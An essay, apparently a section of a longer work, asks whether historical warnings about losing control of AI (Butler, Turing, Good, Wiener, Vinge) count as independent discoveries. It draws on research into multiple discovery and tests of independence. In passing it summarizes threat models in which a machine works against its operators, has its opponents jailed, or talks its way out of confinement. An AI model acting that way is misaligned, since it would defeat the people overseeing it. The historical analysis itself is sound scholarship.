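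Differences between the institutions may explain part of the gap between patents and papers. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Bikard argues that science can share credit among several teams, while the patent system has to give the whole reward to one. An inventor who finds an earlier patent has good reason to drop the idea, and a dropped duplicate never enters the records. Clancy also tried a looser measure, based on how often examiners cited an existing patent when rejecting a later application for lack of novelty. It suggests that later inventors reinvent up to 8 per cent of patented inventions over a decade, but the figure includes people who knew the original and failed to change it enough.

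The protein study deserves the most weight, because its list of projects is nearly complete, its measure of similarity is objective, and there is good reason to believe the teams worked separately. It is also a narrow case, because each protein has one right answer. Hill and Stein chose the field partly because questions in subjects such as economics are too open-ended to compare in this way.

### Communities cut off from each other

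These methods mostly detect discoveries made at nearly the same time. To learn whether someone else would have made a discovery years later, researchers need cases where news of the first one didn't spread, and war and political division have provided two.

The First World War split scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of scientific papers into English and measured how closely each resembled the five most similar titles from each side. Before 1914, American papers resembled German ones about as much as they resembled one another. During the war, the resemblance between the two sides' papers declined year after year, and it did not fully recover afterwards.

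If the state of knowledge determined what people discovered next, the research of two groups that started with the same knowledge should have stayed more similar than it did. The war is an imperfect test, though, because each side had its own shortages and weapons programmes, which would have made their research diverge even if the journals had arrived on time. Similar titles also measure shared topics more than shared discoveries.

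The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, who studied American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed, describe whole areas that grew up around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold in Moscow but attracted much less work in the United States. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked every American who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician could help because mathematicians in the Soviet Union had worked extensively on such problems.

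These examples show that able people can miss an idea within their reach for decades, but not how often that happens. Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet research had no clear effect on the overall quality of mathematics, perhaps because the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain or because Americans had found them independently. Clancy suggests testing this directly by taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and looking for American equivalents.

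### The chance of rediscovery

Clancy also used the measured rates to calculate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if its discoverer gives it up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is p in any year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰. This is 67 per cent at 2 per cent a year and 54 per cent at 3 per cent, so an ordinary idea is more likely than not to stay unpublished for two decades. If the 2 to 3 per cent risk is spread over a two-year project, the chance rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, which Clancy considers possible for important work, it falls to 12 per cent.

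The calculation assumes that an idea's chance of rediscovery stays constant over time, although it might rise as a field grows or fall as fashions change. It also assumes that every idea has the same chance, which the long tails make doubtful. If chances vary, the same average rate could mean that most ideas are unlikely to be rediscovered within twenty years and a few are nearly certain to be. Suppose that nine ideas in ten have a 1 per cent chance of rediscovery each year and the tenth has a 15 per cent chance. The average is 2.4 per cent, in the middle of Clancy's range. If every idea had that average chance, 62 per cent would not have been rediscovered after twenty years. With the uneven chances, 74 per cent would not have been, but almost all of the popular tenth would have been.

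### Ideas that look important in advance

There is good evidence that important problems attract more discoverers, but less agreement about how many more. Hill and Stein (*Race to the Bottom*, 2025) measured the promise of each protein structure by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only what a researcher could have known before starting, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The most promising structures were in races more than 10 per cent of the time, and the least promising less than 6 per cent. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of promise raised the chance of a race by about 60 per cent. Clancy's step from 2 or 3 per cent to 10 per cent is much larger, a three- to fivefold increase, so the 12 per cent figure is better read as an illustration than an estimate. However, the race figures may understate the difference,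 since they include only teams that finished their work.

The rates are much higher for major inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter reviewed about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically significant. Potter found more than one serious attempt or workable description for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72, or 38 per cent. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent "almost all" significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count does not support that, since 118 of the inventions had no second success or near-success.

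Potter's 38 per cent is almost two thousand times the rate from patent interferences. Much of the gap must come from what each method counts. Potter chose inventions that turned out to matter, counted near-successes, and generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent. Historians also look for forgotten rivals to the inventors of famous inventions, which they don't do for minor ones.

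Clancy argues that an idea attracts many people only when its importance is clear in advance. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose value nobody sees until later. The importance of controlling AI is clear in advance, since anyone who takes seriously the possibility of machines more capable than people can see at once that losing control of them would matter. Having this thought also takes far less work than solving a protein structure, so many more people could have it.

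One should therefore expect repetition. Even at the ordinary rate, where an idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of occurring to someone else, the chance that it does so at least once in 88 years is 83 to 93 per cent. That is the time between Samuel Butler's essay of 1863 and Turing's warnings of 1951. At 10 per cent a year, repetition is practically certain. These rates come from research projects, and nobody has measured one for worries, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, it is hard to treat a second or third appearance of the concern as remarkable in itself.

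An idea that looks important also spreads quickly. The protein teams could work without knowing about each other because the data bank kept their results secret for a few months, whereas warnings about machines appeared in essays, novels and broadcasts. As more people heard these warnings, fewer were left who could arrive at the concern on their own. Later warnings may therefore include fewer independent discoveries than early ones, even if there are far more of them.

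## When two people have had the same idea

The first premise of the convergence argument depends on different people having had the same worry, which is harder to establish than whether two teams have solved the same protein structure. Critics have long objected that lists of multiple discoveries group different ideas under one name. If Butler, Turing, Good, Wiener and Vinge were worried about different things, counting them together gives little support to any one of those worries.

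### The pioneers of energy conservation

In 1959 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn examined a standard example of a multiple, the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form, for example from motion to heat, while the total stays the same. Kuhn counted twelve people who had grasped some part of it in the decades around 1840. Four of them, Julius Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, stated the principle in general form and gave figures to support it. Four more, including Sadi Carnot, had concluded that heat and work can be exchanged at a fixed rate. The other four, including Michael Faraday and the chemists Justus von Liebig and Karl Friedrich Mohr, described natural phenomena as the effects of a single force that takes many forms.

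Kuhn concluded that no two of the twelve had said the same thing. Mohr defended the theory that heat is motion, while Liebig discussed the limits of the electric motor, and a historian has to choose excerpts skilfully to make their ideas look alike. Kuhn compared the overlaps among the twelve to an unfinished crossword. He thought they had found the parts from which others soon put the principle together, and that their work looks like one discovery only in hindsight.

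Historians still argue about the case. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, calls Kuhn's study "as flawed as it was insightful", expands his list of pioneers from twelve to twenty and gives a different account of what prompted them. But a longer list does not mean that their ideas overlapped more, since each new pioneer may have had a different part of the idea.

The same difficulty can arise with a single substance. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn pointed out that at least three people have a claim to having discovered oxygen. Carl Scheele prepared the gas early but published late. Joseph Priestley collected it in 1774 and took it first for nitrous oxide, then for ordinary air with less phlogiston, the substance chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier came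 to see it as a distinct gas. Their beliefs differed, but chemists can still call it one discovery because all three had the same gas in their vessels. The machines Butler and Turing wrote about did not exist, so we can compare only what each author wrote.

### Central messages and passing remarks

In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a strict rule that people have discovered an idea only if it is the central message of their work. A passing remark does not count, because its author evidently did not see why it mattered. Patinkin's main case was John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Some economists thought that Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Stockholm had reached the same theory independently. Patinkin took Keynes's central message to be that changes in total output bring saving and investment back into balance. He judged that Kalecki was mainly explaining cycles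 of investment and the Swedes mainly movements in prices, and he concluded that Keynes's theory was not a multiple discovery.

This rule is useful here because several of the early warnings take up only a few lines in a text about something else. But Patinkin designed it to decide who deserves credit, not how strongly a person's belief counts as evidence. Someone who mentions a danger in one sentence may believe in it firmly. The brevity suggests only that the author had not thought much about it or did not consider it worth the audience's time. A passing remark still supports premise 1, though less than a worked-out argument does.

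### Reading later ideas into earlier texts

Merton, who did more than anyone to promote the idea of multiple discovery, also warned against seeing it too often. He called the habit of reading a later idea back into earlier, vaguer texts *adumbrationism*. He liked a remark by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it."

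Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, shows how hard the habit is to avoid. It files Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* under "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's much later term for a machine carrying out its goal in a way its makers never wanted. The match is good, since the robots, ordered to guard people from harm, end up interfering in every part of their lives. The entry for John von Neumann is more doubtful. It credits him with coming "very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion" in 1949, because he wrote that automata above a certain size could produce others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. But he was explaining how a machine could reproduce without its offspring getting simpler, and the passage does not mention machines outthinking people.

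Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more careful with another of von Neumann's remarks, about accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge had good reason to claim a famous forerunner for his own idea, but he wrote that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress" and not of superhuman minds.

Selective quotation can have the same effect as a modern label. Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, in 1863. In Muehlhauser's extract, Butler predicts that people will become "the inferior race" and that machines will hold supremacy, then calls for war on the machines. The first ellipsis skips a long passage in which the machines are free of envy and greed, rule kindly, and leave people better off than before. Anyone who read only the extract would think Butler much more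 alarmed than the full letter suggests.

The historian Quentin Skinner gave the classic warning about this in 1969, when he objected to historians who turn a writer's scattered remarks into a doctrine. One of his examples was the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua. Some historians had credited Marsilius with a theory of the separation of powers, although the debate about that theory began centuries after his death. Skinner's test was whether the author could ever have accepted the historian's description of what he meant. Kuhn had learned a similar lesson as a young man from Aristotle's physics, which bewildered him until he could read it "undistorted by knowledge of subsequent science", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*.

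Skinner's test allows descriptions in modern words. Turing would surely have accepted that he expected machines to become more intelligent than people. He is much less likely to have accepted that he was describing the modern alignment problem, because he did not discuss what happens when a machine pursues a badly chosen goal.

### How alike is alike enough

Defenders of multiples can reply that the critics' standard is too strict. If only identical ideas counted, there would be almost no multiples, and even two lectures by the same person might not count as the same idea. Merton required ideas to be either the same in substance or equivalent in function.

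Mathematicians can sometimes prove that two ideas are equivalent. In an appendix to his 1936 paper, Turing showed that his definition of a computable function picked out exactly the same functions as Church's, although his used an imaginary machine and Church's a formal notation. In other fields, the discoverers' own reactions are often the best guide to whether they had the same idea. When Wallace's essay reached Darwin in 1858, Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that Wallace could not have made a better short abstract of Darwin's unpublished sketch. Historians have since pointed out differences. For instance, Darwin relied on an analogy with selective breeding, while Wallace argued that domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones. Still, Darwin thought the resemblance was close, even though he had more to lose from it than anyone.

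Nobody can prove two warnings equivalent in the way Turing proved two definitions of computability equivalent. The best substitute is to divide the AI control concern into smaller propositions and compare authors on each. This weakens the objection from Kuhn's crossword, because two people who filled in the same square agree about that square even if they differ on the others.

### Six component claims

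The concern divides into six component claims:

1. Machines may surpass people.
2. Self-improvement may make this sudden.
3. A machine may fulfil its stated goal in unwanted ways.
4. Switching it off, or restraining it in some other way, may fail.
5. The outcome may be catastrophic.
6. Precautions should begin now.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. A machine far less capable than a person can fulfil its goal in an unwanted way, and machines could surpass people without doing harm.

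The early texts vary widely in form. Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, and he returned to the subject that year in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a second BBC broadcast. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) appeared in *Science*. Good wrote about the subject repeatedly. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) was a lecture at IBM on artificial neurons, with a few closing paragraphs on what might follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) was a long paper that mixed forecasts with a theory of how the brain stores meaning. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) surveyed the history and future uses of computers.

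In the table, a claim is central if it is one of the text's main points, judging by the title, abstract, opening, conclusion or the space given to it. It is passing if the author only mentions it briefly.

| Component claim | Butler (1863) | Turing (1951) | Good (1959, 1965, 1970) | Wiener (1960) | Vinge (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines may surpass people | Central | Passing | Passing in 1959, central in 1965 and 1970 | Central, but only for particular tasks | Central |
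| 2. Self-improvement may make this sudden | Absent | Passing | Passing in 1959, central in 1965 | Absent | Central |
| 3. A machine may fulfil its goal in unwanted ways | Absent | Absent | Absent in 1959 and 1965 | Central | Passing |
| 4. Switching it off or restraining it may fail | Passing | Absent | Passing in 1965 and 1970 | Central | Central |
| 5. The outcome may be catastrophic | Passing | Passing | Passing in 1959 and 1965, central in 1970 | Central | Central |
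| 6. Precautions should begin now | Central, if he meant it | Absent | Passing in 1959, absent in 1965, central in 1970 | Central | Passing |

Some of these judgements are close. Vinge asks in his abstract whether people can guide events so as to survive, which might make the sixth claim central, but he has little confidence in any precaution. None of the five authors makes all six claims central, and only Vinge, the latest of them, at least touches on all six in a single text.

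### Whether Butler meant it

How much Butler's letter to The Press counts as evidence depends on how seriously one takes him. He predicts that people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and "probably better off" for it. Two paragraphs later he calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He also jokes that people would like nothing better than a fertile union between two steam engines.

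Butler's other writings do not suggest a settled conviction. In 1865 he took nearly the opposite view in the same newspaper, treating machines as extra limbs that extend human powers. An editor's note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays* connects the 1863 letter with the origins of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the argument comes from an invented author whose book the narrator translates. This author rejects destroying all machines, because people could not live without them, and expects the change to be so gradual that there is "no occasion for anxiety" about people's happiness, as long as they remain useful to the machines. In 1872 Butler wrote to Darwin that he had first developed the idea for fun, with no serious meaning.

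A satirist can put forward a view without holding it. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published a pamphlet that urged savage treatment of religious Dissenters. He was a Dissenter himself, mocking the people who talked like that, so a historian who counted him among the persecutors would get his opinion backwards. Butler's case is less clear, because he was playing with an analogy between machines and species and had no obvious opponent to mock. He kept returning to the joke for nine years, so he probably found something compelling in it. He certainly had the idea that machines might succeed people, so he belongs in its history. But the convergence argument needs people who believed the claim, and there is little evidence that he did.

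### Where the authors agree

Agreement is widest on the first claim. Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Turing thought that machines, once they began to think, would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity. Their time scales differed greatly. Butler expected humans to become inferior "in the course of ages", and Turing, in his second broadcast, spoke of the next thousand years. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

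Wiener agreed only in part. He reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, but he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. His warning did not depend on machines surpassing people in general. He thought machines were dangerous because they act faster than people can follow, and even a machine without great intelligence could do that.

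All five also touched on catastrophe, but they had different outcomes in mind. In his second broadcast, Turing dwelt on humiliation and compared being overtaken by machines to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. Wiener imagined a machine trained on war games that wins on points while sacrificing national survival. Vinge took human extinction seriously and suggested it might not be the most frightening possibility.

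Good's view is the easiest to misread. Gizmodo says his passage about the intelligence explosion is "rarely left out" of discussions of AI. Vinge quotes that passage but not the paper's first sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine *early*. In 1965 Good thought such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He put its value at a million times that of Keynes, whom another author had valued at £100,000 million, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

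Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. The complaint is fair to Good's 1965 paper but not to his work as a whole. In 1959 Good had written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". In 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he considered a world in which machines without consciousness had replaced people. He valued such a world at zero, which he thought was better than many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. Good and Vinge both thought that machines might replace people, and neither was sure that this would be the worst outcome.

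### Different reasons for the same claim

Four of the writers doubted that people could always stop the machines, each for a different reason. Butler thought people would become too dependent on them. His letter suggests that people who can no longer destroy their machines are already slaves, and his invented author in *Erewhon* warns that suddenly giving up steam power would bring anarchy. Wiener worried that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they cannot sense the position of their body.

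Good and Vinge added a machine that works against its operators. In 1970 Good described how such a machine might recommend its own staff, see that they were well paid, replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or jailed. Vinge argued that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that a prisoner with years to plan would come up with helpful advice for the masters that led to the prisoner's escape.

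Turing did not make this claim. In his second broadcast, he said that people would feel humbled even if they could keep machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments.

The variety of reasons helps the convergence argument somewhat, since the claim could survive if any one of them failed. However, the reasons call for different remedies. If Wiener was right, slower machines or better instruments would help, but neither would do much if the machine had talked its operator out of switching it off. If the fourth claim means that a machine may actively prevent people from switching it off, only Good and Vinge support it, and Vinge had read Good.

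The second claim has equally narrow support. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design a better one, which could then do the same. Vinge quoted and adopted this argument. Turing came close when he suggested that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, but he was describing faster learning and did not mention machines redesigning themselves. Butler noted that machines already helped to make other machines, but he expected their progress to take ages. Wiener did not discuss self-improvement of this kind.

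Wiener, Good and Vinge gave conflicting advice about precautions. Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and he rejected the assumption that faster is always better. In 1959 Good recommended more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because he feared a very short transition from poor machines to excellent ones and hoped this work would lengthen it. In 1965 he wanted the machine built soon. By 1970 he was proposing an association to deal with the dangers, and he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Vinge thought laws against superhuman machines would fail, because whoever broke them would gain too much. He suggested more research on using computers to extend human intelligence, as another route to superhuman intelligence.

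The third claim is the closest of the six to what researchers now call the alignment problem, but it has the least support, because Wiener is the only one of the five who argued for it. He described a bottle factory with a program that maximises production and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, and he warned that the purpose people put into a machine must be the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Good, in 1959, thought the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not ask whether a machine might serve them in a way they would hate. Vinge came nearest to Wiener's warning in a parenthesis, when he imagined a creature that could grant "your every safe wish (whatever that means)".

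## Independence and the tests for it

Good and Vinge both argued that machines able to redesign themselves could quickly surpass people. But Vinge had read Good and quoted the argument, so their agreement shows only that Good persuaded Vinge. Most pairs of authors are harder to judge, because people read, hear and half remember things without leaving any record.

### Degrees of independence

Two people reach an idea independently if neither got it from the other and they did not both get it from a close common source, such as an earlier book or a shared teacher. Independence in this sense comes in degrees.

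| Degree, from least to most independent | What connects the two people |
|---|---|
| Direct transmission | One of them got the idea from the other by reading, talk or teaching, perhaps through a go-between |
| Close common source | Both took the idea, or the decisive step towards it, from the same text, person or story |
| Shared culture | Both grew up with similar books, stories and public worries |
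| Shared technical problem | Both worked on the same problem with similar tools, but had little else in common |
| Full isolation | Nothing beyond human nature and the facts themselves |

A common source matters less when it takes a lot of work to get from it to the conclusion. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, describes three independent proofs, from around 2003, that algebraic structures called Moufang loops obey a rule long known to hold for simpler ones. All three relied on the same 70-page classification from 1987, but each author still had to find the proof. Similarly, Darwin and Wallace both took from Malthus the observation that populations outgrow their food, but thousands of other people read Malthus without concluding that the resulting struggle to survive could turn one species into another. But a novel in which machines overthrow their makers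 already contains the conclusion, so if two people took their worry about AI from it, the second person's worry adds very little evidence.

For the same reason, a shared culture ranks below a shared technical problem. People can get answers as well as questions from their culture, but mostly just the question from a technical problem. In 1954 Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, at the American research institute RAND, reported a theorem that the most a network can carry equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck. Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in a doctoral thesis in Bratislava two years later. Whitty finds the coincidence unsurprising, given what mathematicians and industry cared about at the time, but Kotzig still had to work out the proof.

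Hardly anyone is fully isolated. Merton argued that discoverers who are far apart still respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces", and he called the Robinson Crusoe of science a figment. Bikard writes, "People have the same ideas because they live in the same world." Some of this sharing is harmless. Two astronomers agree about an eclipse because they both saw it, and that is why their reports are useful. Sharing is a problem when something two people share would have led them to the same belief even if that belief were false. A later section defines this condition precisely, under the name conditional independence.

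### Borrowing an idea and checking it

Where a person got an idea is a separate question from whether that person checked it. The Berlin astronomer Johann Galle learned where to look for Neptune from a letter by Le Verrier, so he did not arrive at the idea independently. His sighting was still better evidence for the planet than a third calculation would have been, even one by somebody who had never heard of Adams or Le Verrier.

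The pharmacologist Otto Loewi woke one night with an idea for an experiment, went to his laboratory and within two hours had shown that nerves transmit signals chemically. Merton reports that years later a former student reminded Loewi that he had set out the basic idea eighteen years before that night. Loewi had entirely forgotten this. He tested the idea only the second time he had it, and the test would have been just as good if he had taken the idea from a rival.

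People can also come up with an idea on their own and never test it, which is common with forecasts. If someone imagines machines taking over and writes it down the same evening, that is evidence about what people tend to think, but only weak evidence about machines. Someone who reads Bostrom and then spends a year looking for a flaw in his argument is not an independent discoverer, but may add more evidence about machines.

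Signs of a real check include answering objections that the source did not consider, reporting a new calculation or experiment, and departing from the source on some point. An author who repeats the source's argument with the source's examples probably did not check much. Even a real check can depend on the source, because people who learn a question from someone else often pick up that person's view of what would answer it. It is therefore best to give each author two grades, one for the origin of the idea and one for the checking.

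### Citations and their absence

To follow a citation trail, a historian needs each author's publications in their original, dated versions. A citation shows that the author knew of the earlier work by the time of publication, but the idea may not have come from there, because authors often add references late, when a colleague or referee points out a predecessor.

Even an open acknowledgement of influence can mislead. Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, suggests that an author may claim a debt that did not exist because he picked up the earlier writer's views from other people, wants to be associated with a famous name, or is hiding a duller or more dangerous source. Skinner concluded that such testimony is evidence about the later author's biography and cannot establish a link between the two writers. This seems too strict when the later author reproduces the earlier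 argument at length, as Vinge did with Good's.

A missing citation is much weaker evidence of independence than a citation is of influence. Newspaper articles, novels and broadcasts rarely have references. Scholars also stop citing an idea once it is so familiar in their field that people use it without naming its originator, and often without knowing who that was. Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation*. Biologists, for example, rarely cite Watson and Crick when they mention the double helix.

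This also happened to Merton's 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. Garfield found more than 240 papers that cited it and some 60,000 that used the term, or about 250 for every citation. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the citation index began only in 1956 and many writers must have used the phrase as ordinary English. But once an idea is in general use, a missing citation is weak evidence that someone reached it independently.

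People also forget what they have read and later mistake the memory for a new idea, which psychologists call *cryptomnesia*. In a 1956 statistics textbook, W. Allen Wallis and Harry Roberts numbered each table by the page it was on. An economist wrote to point out that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office in Chicago, among books a predecessor had left him. He could not remember opening it, but thought he might have seen the system there, forgotten it and then thought of it "fresh". Sigmund Freud had a similar experience with free association, the method of saying whatever comes to mind. He had received the works of the writer Ludwig Börne at fourteen and still had the book fifty years later. One essay in it recommended much the same method to writers. Freud could not remember the essay, but thought it might be the hidden source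 of his own method. An honest denial of borrowing is therefore evidence of independence, but it does not prove it.

Citations can show that two papers share a source, as well as that one drew on the other. Garfield often found unwitting duplicates by looking for papers that cited the same earlier works. Shared citations show that two authors drew on the same literature, but not whether either knew of the other.

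Bikard and Marx, in *Hubs as lampposts*, use the citations of later authors instead. They describe a search that began with 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals and looked for pairs of papers that these articles cited together. The two papers had to have different authors, be no more than a calendar year apart and have at least five citations each. More than half of the articles that cited either paper had to cite both. For example, if 60 articles cite each paper and 45 cite both, then 75 cite at least one, and the overlap is 45/75, or 60 per cent. Finally, every article that cited both had to cite them side by side or in the same bracket. This left 720 pairs, covering 578 discoveries.

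The pattern is good evidence that specialists give two papers joint credit for one finding, but weaker evidence that the teams worked separately. The short gap between the papers makes copying from print less likely, but the teams could have talked. The method would also work badly for famous warnings about machines, because once a few reviews have listed the same names together, later authors copy the list, and any two people on it begin to look like twins.

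### Contact, shared venues and money

Historians test for personal contact using letters, diaries, staff lists and visitors' books. A meeting shows only that one person had the opportunity to pass on an idea. J. L. Moreno, a pioneer of group psychotherapy, complained that students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin had attended his workshops and then used his ideas under new names. An attendance list could confirm that the students were there, but not that they got their ideas from him.

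Courts that decide whether one song copies another face the same problem. In a 1952 case, an American court noted that people connected with the two songs had personal and professional contact. Charles Cronin, who comments on music copyright cases, suggests that this may have influenced the decision more than the judge acknowledged. Historians can make the same mistake, because a vague resemblance looks much more like borrowing once they find evidence of a letter or a meeting.

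If historians find no contact between two discoverers, that is weak evidence of independence unless the records are nearly complete, and even then the idea may have travelled through a third person. The evidence is stronger when contact would have been difficult, as it was between scientists on opposite sides in the First World War.

Shared venues, such as conferences, journals, departments and mailing lists, leave records such as programmes, tables of contents and archives. Bikard and Marx found some evidence that venues help to spread ideas. They studied 147 discoveries that two or more teams had published separately, and looked at which of the papers companies cited in their patents. Papers with an author in a "hub", a place with a lot of commercial research in the field, were about 10 per cent more likely to be cited. The effect was strongest in cities that hosted many scientific conferences.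 Differences in content are unlikely to explain the higher citation rate, since the competing papers reported the same finding. Informal talk is a plausible explanation, although the study did not observe any.

A shared venue can also be a result of convergence. In the collection of simultaneous discoveries that Bikard and Marx used, 46 per cent appeared back to back in the same journal issue. Editors sometimes pair papers this way when they recognise a tie. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for Darwin's and Wallace's papers to come out together in 1858, after Wallace's essay arrived. People who already worry about something also seek out meetings about it, so it helps to know whether each person expressed the view before or after first attending.

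Testing whether funding influenced someone's view requires the dates of the grants and, ideally, the applications and the funder's instructions. A grant that arrived before the person expressed the view could have shaped it, by rewarding a particular conclusion or by paying for the time to reach it. A later grant cannot have caused the view, though it may have helped to spread it or discouraged the person from giving it up. The dates can mislead, because researchers may know what a funder wants long before they receive a grant.

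Even early funding is ambiguous evidence, since funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. Historians disagree, for example, about how far the Rockefeller Foundation's grants of the 1930s created molecular biology and how far they paid for work that scientists would have done anyway. Two researchers with the same funder may also have taken the same idea from its call for proposals. A clean financial record rules out money as the cause, but researchers can still get an idea from something they read.

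### Dated private records

Notebooks, drafts and letters provide the best evidence of independence. Someone who wrote an idea down before another person disclosed it cannot have got it from that disclosure. Skinner doubted that historians could ever prove influence, but accepted that dates could disprove it. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed, dated packets since the eighteenth century so that researchers could later prove what they had known and when.

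A private record can show only that the person who wrote it reached an idea independently. Darwin set out natural selection in a sketch of 1842 and an essay of 1844, so he cannot have got it from the essay that Wallace sent him in 1858. The case that Wallace didn't get it from Darwin rests partly on how little Darwin seems to have disclosed. He had published nothing on the theory, and when he told Wallace in 1857 that he had been working on species for twenty years, he did not explain his mechanism.

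Authors sometimes revise their private notes later, and a historian who knows what came next may read too much into a vague early entry. A dated note also cannot rule out an older common source. The absence of notes proves almost nothing, since most people do not write down most of what they think. Recollections are a poor substitute for notes. Joseph Priestley admitted that he had more than once carried out experiments whose results he had already published.

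### Details that the subject does not require

Two accurate descriptions of the same thing will resemble each other even if their authors never met. A better sign of a connection is a shared detail that neither the facts nor the problem required. Several fields have developed versions of this test, which requires the full text of both descriptions.

Scholars who edit ancient texts look for shared mistakes. If two manuscripts agree on a correct reading, both may preserve what the author wrote, but if they share a mistake, they probably descend from the same faulty copy. The classicist Paul Maas, who set out the rules in the 1920s, required mistakes that two scribes were unlikely to make separately. Skipping a line because two lines end in the same word does not count, since scribes often did it. Mistakes can also rule out copying. If one manuscript lacks a passage that another has, and no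 scribe could have restored it by guesswork, the second manuscript was not copied from the first alone.

Adams and Le Verrier made the same mistake about Neptune's distance because they had used the same rule, not because one had copied the other. In general, a shared mistake shows that two texts are connected, but historians need other evidence to find out how.

Anthropologists long argued about whether similar customs and tools in distant places had spread from one people to another or been invented separately. In the late nineteenth century Friedrich Ratzel compared bows from West Africa and Melanesia. He found similarities in the cross-section of the bow, the fastening of the string and the feathering of the arrows, and inferred a historical connection because a bow would work without these particular features. Fritz Graebner later turned this reasoning into two criteria for inferring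 such a connection. The resemblances must not follow from an object's purpose or material, and there must be a good number of them.

The criteria are sensible, but anthropologists found them hard to apply. Edward Tylor argued that the Mexican game patolli had come from Asia because it was so like the Indian game pachisi. In both, players throw lots and move counters around a cross-shaped board. Charles Erasmus objected in 1950 that these features were not separate coincidences, because there are only so many ways to make such a game. Likewise, anyone who imagines a dangerous machine will soon wonder about switching it off, so a mention of the off switch by two authors is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other. If both used the same odd example, that would be much stronger evidence.

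A lack of shared details can also mislead, because an idea can travel without its details. Kroeber called this *stimulus diffusion* in 1940. One of his examples was Sequoyah, who created a script for Cherokee in the early nineteenth century although he could not read English. He knew that English speakers used writing and borrowed some of their letter shapes, but his signs stand for syllables, so the two systems work differently. Similarly, hearing that a famous mathematician expects machines to take control could start someone thinking and leave no trace in their later writing.

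A borrower can also remove the traces of borrowing on purpose. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca believed that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his theory of the ruling class and renamed it the theory of the "elite". Mosca complained that plagiarism is harder to prove in the social sciences than in literature, because anyone can repeat a concept in different words. He was willing to accept that other writers had reached much the same theory independently, but not that Pareto had.

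### Access and similarity in copyright law

American copyright law combines two of these tests. Without a confession, a song's owner normally has to prove copying by showing that the other composer had access to the song and that the two songs are similar enough. The best-known case concerned George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" (1970) and "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962. Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, readily found that Harrison had access to the earlier song. In 1963 "He's So Fine" had spent five weeks at number one in the United States, and it was at number twelve in Britain on a day when the Beatles were at number one.

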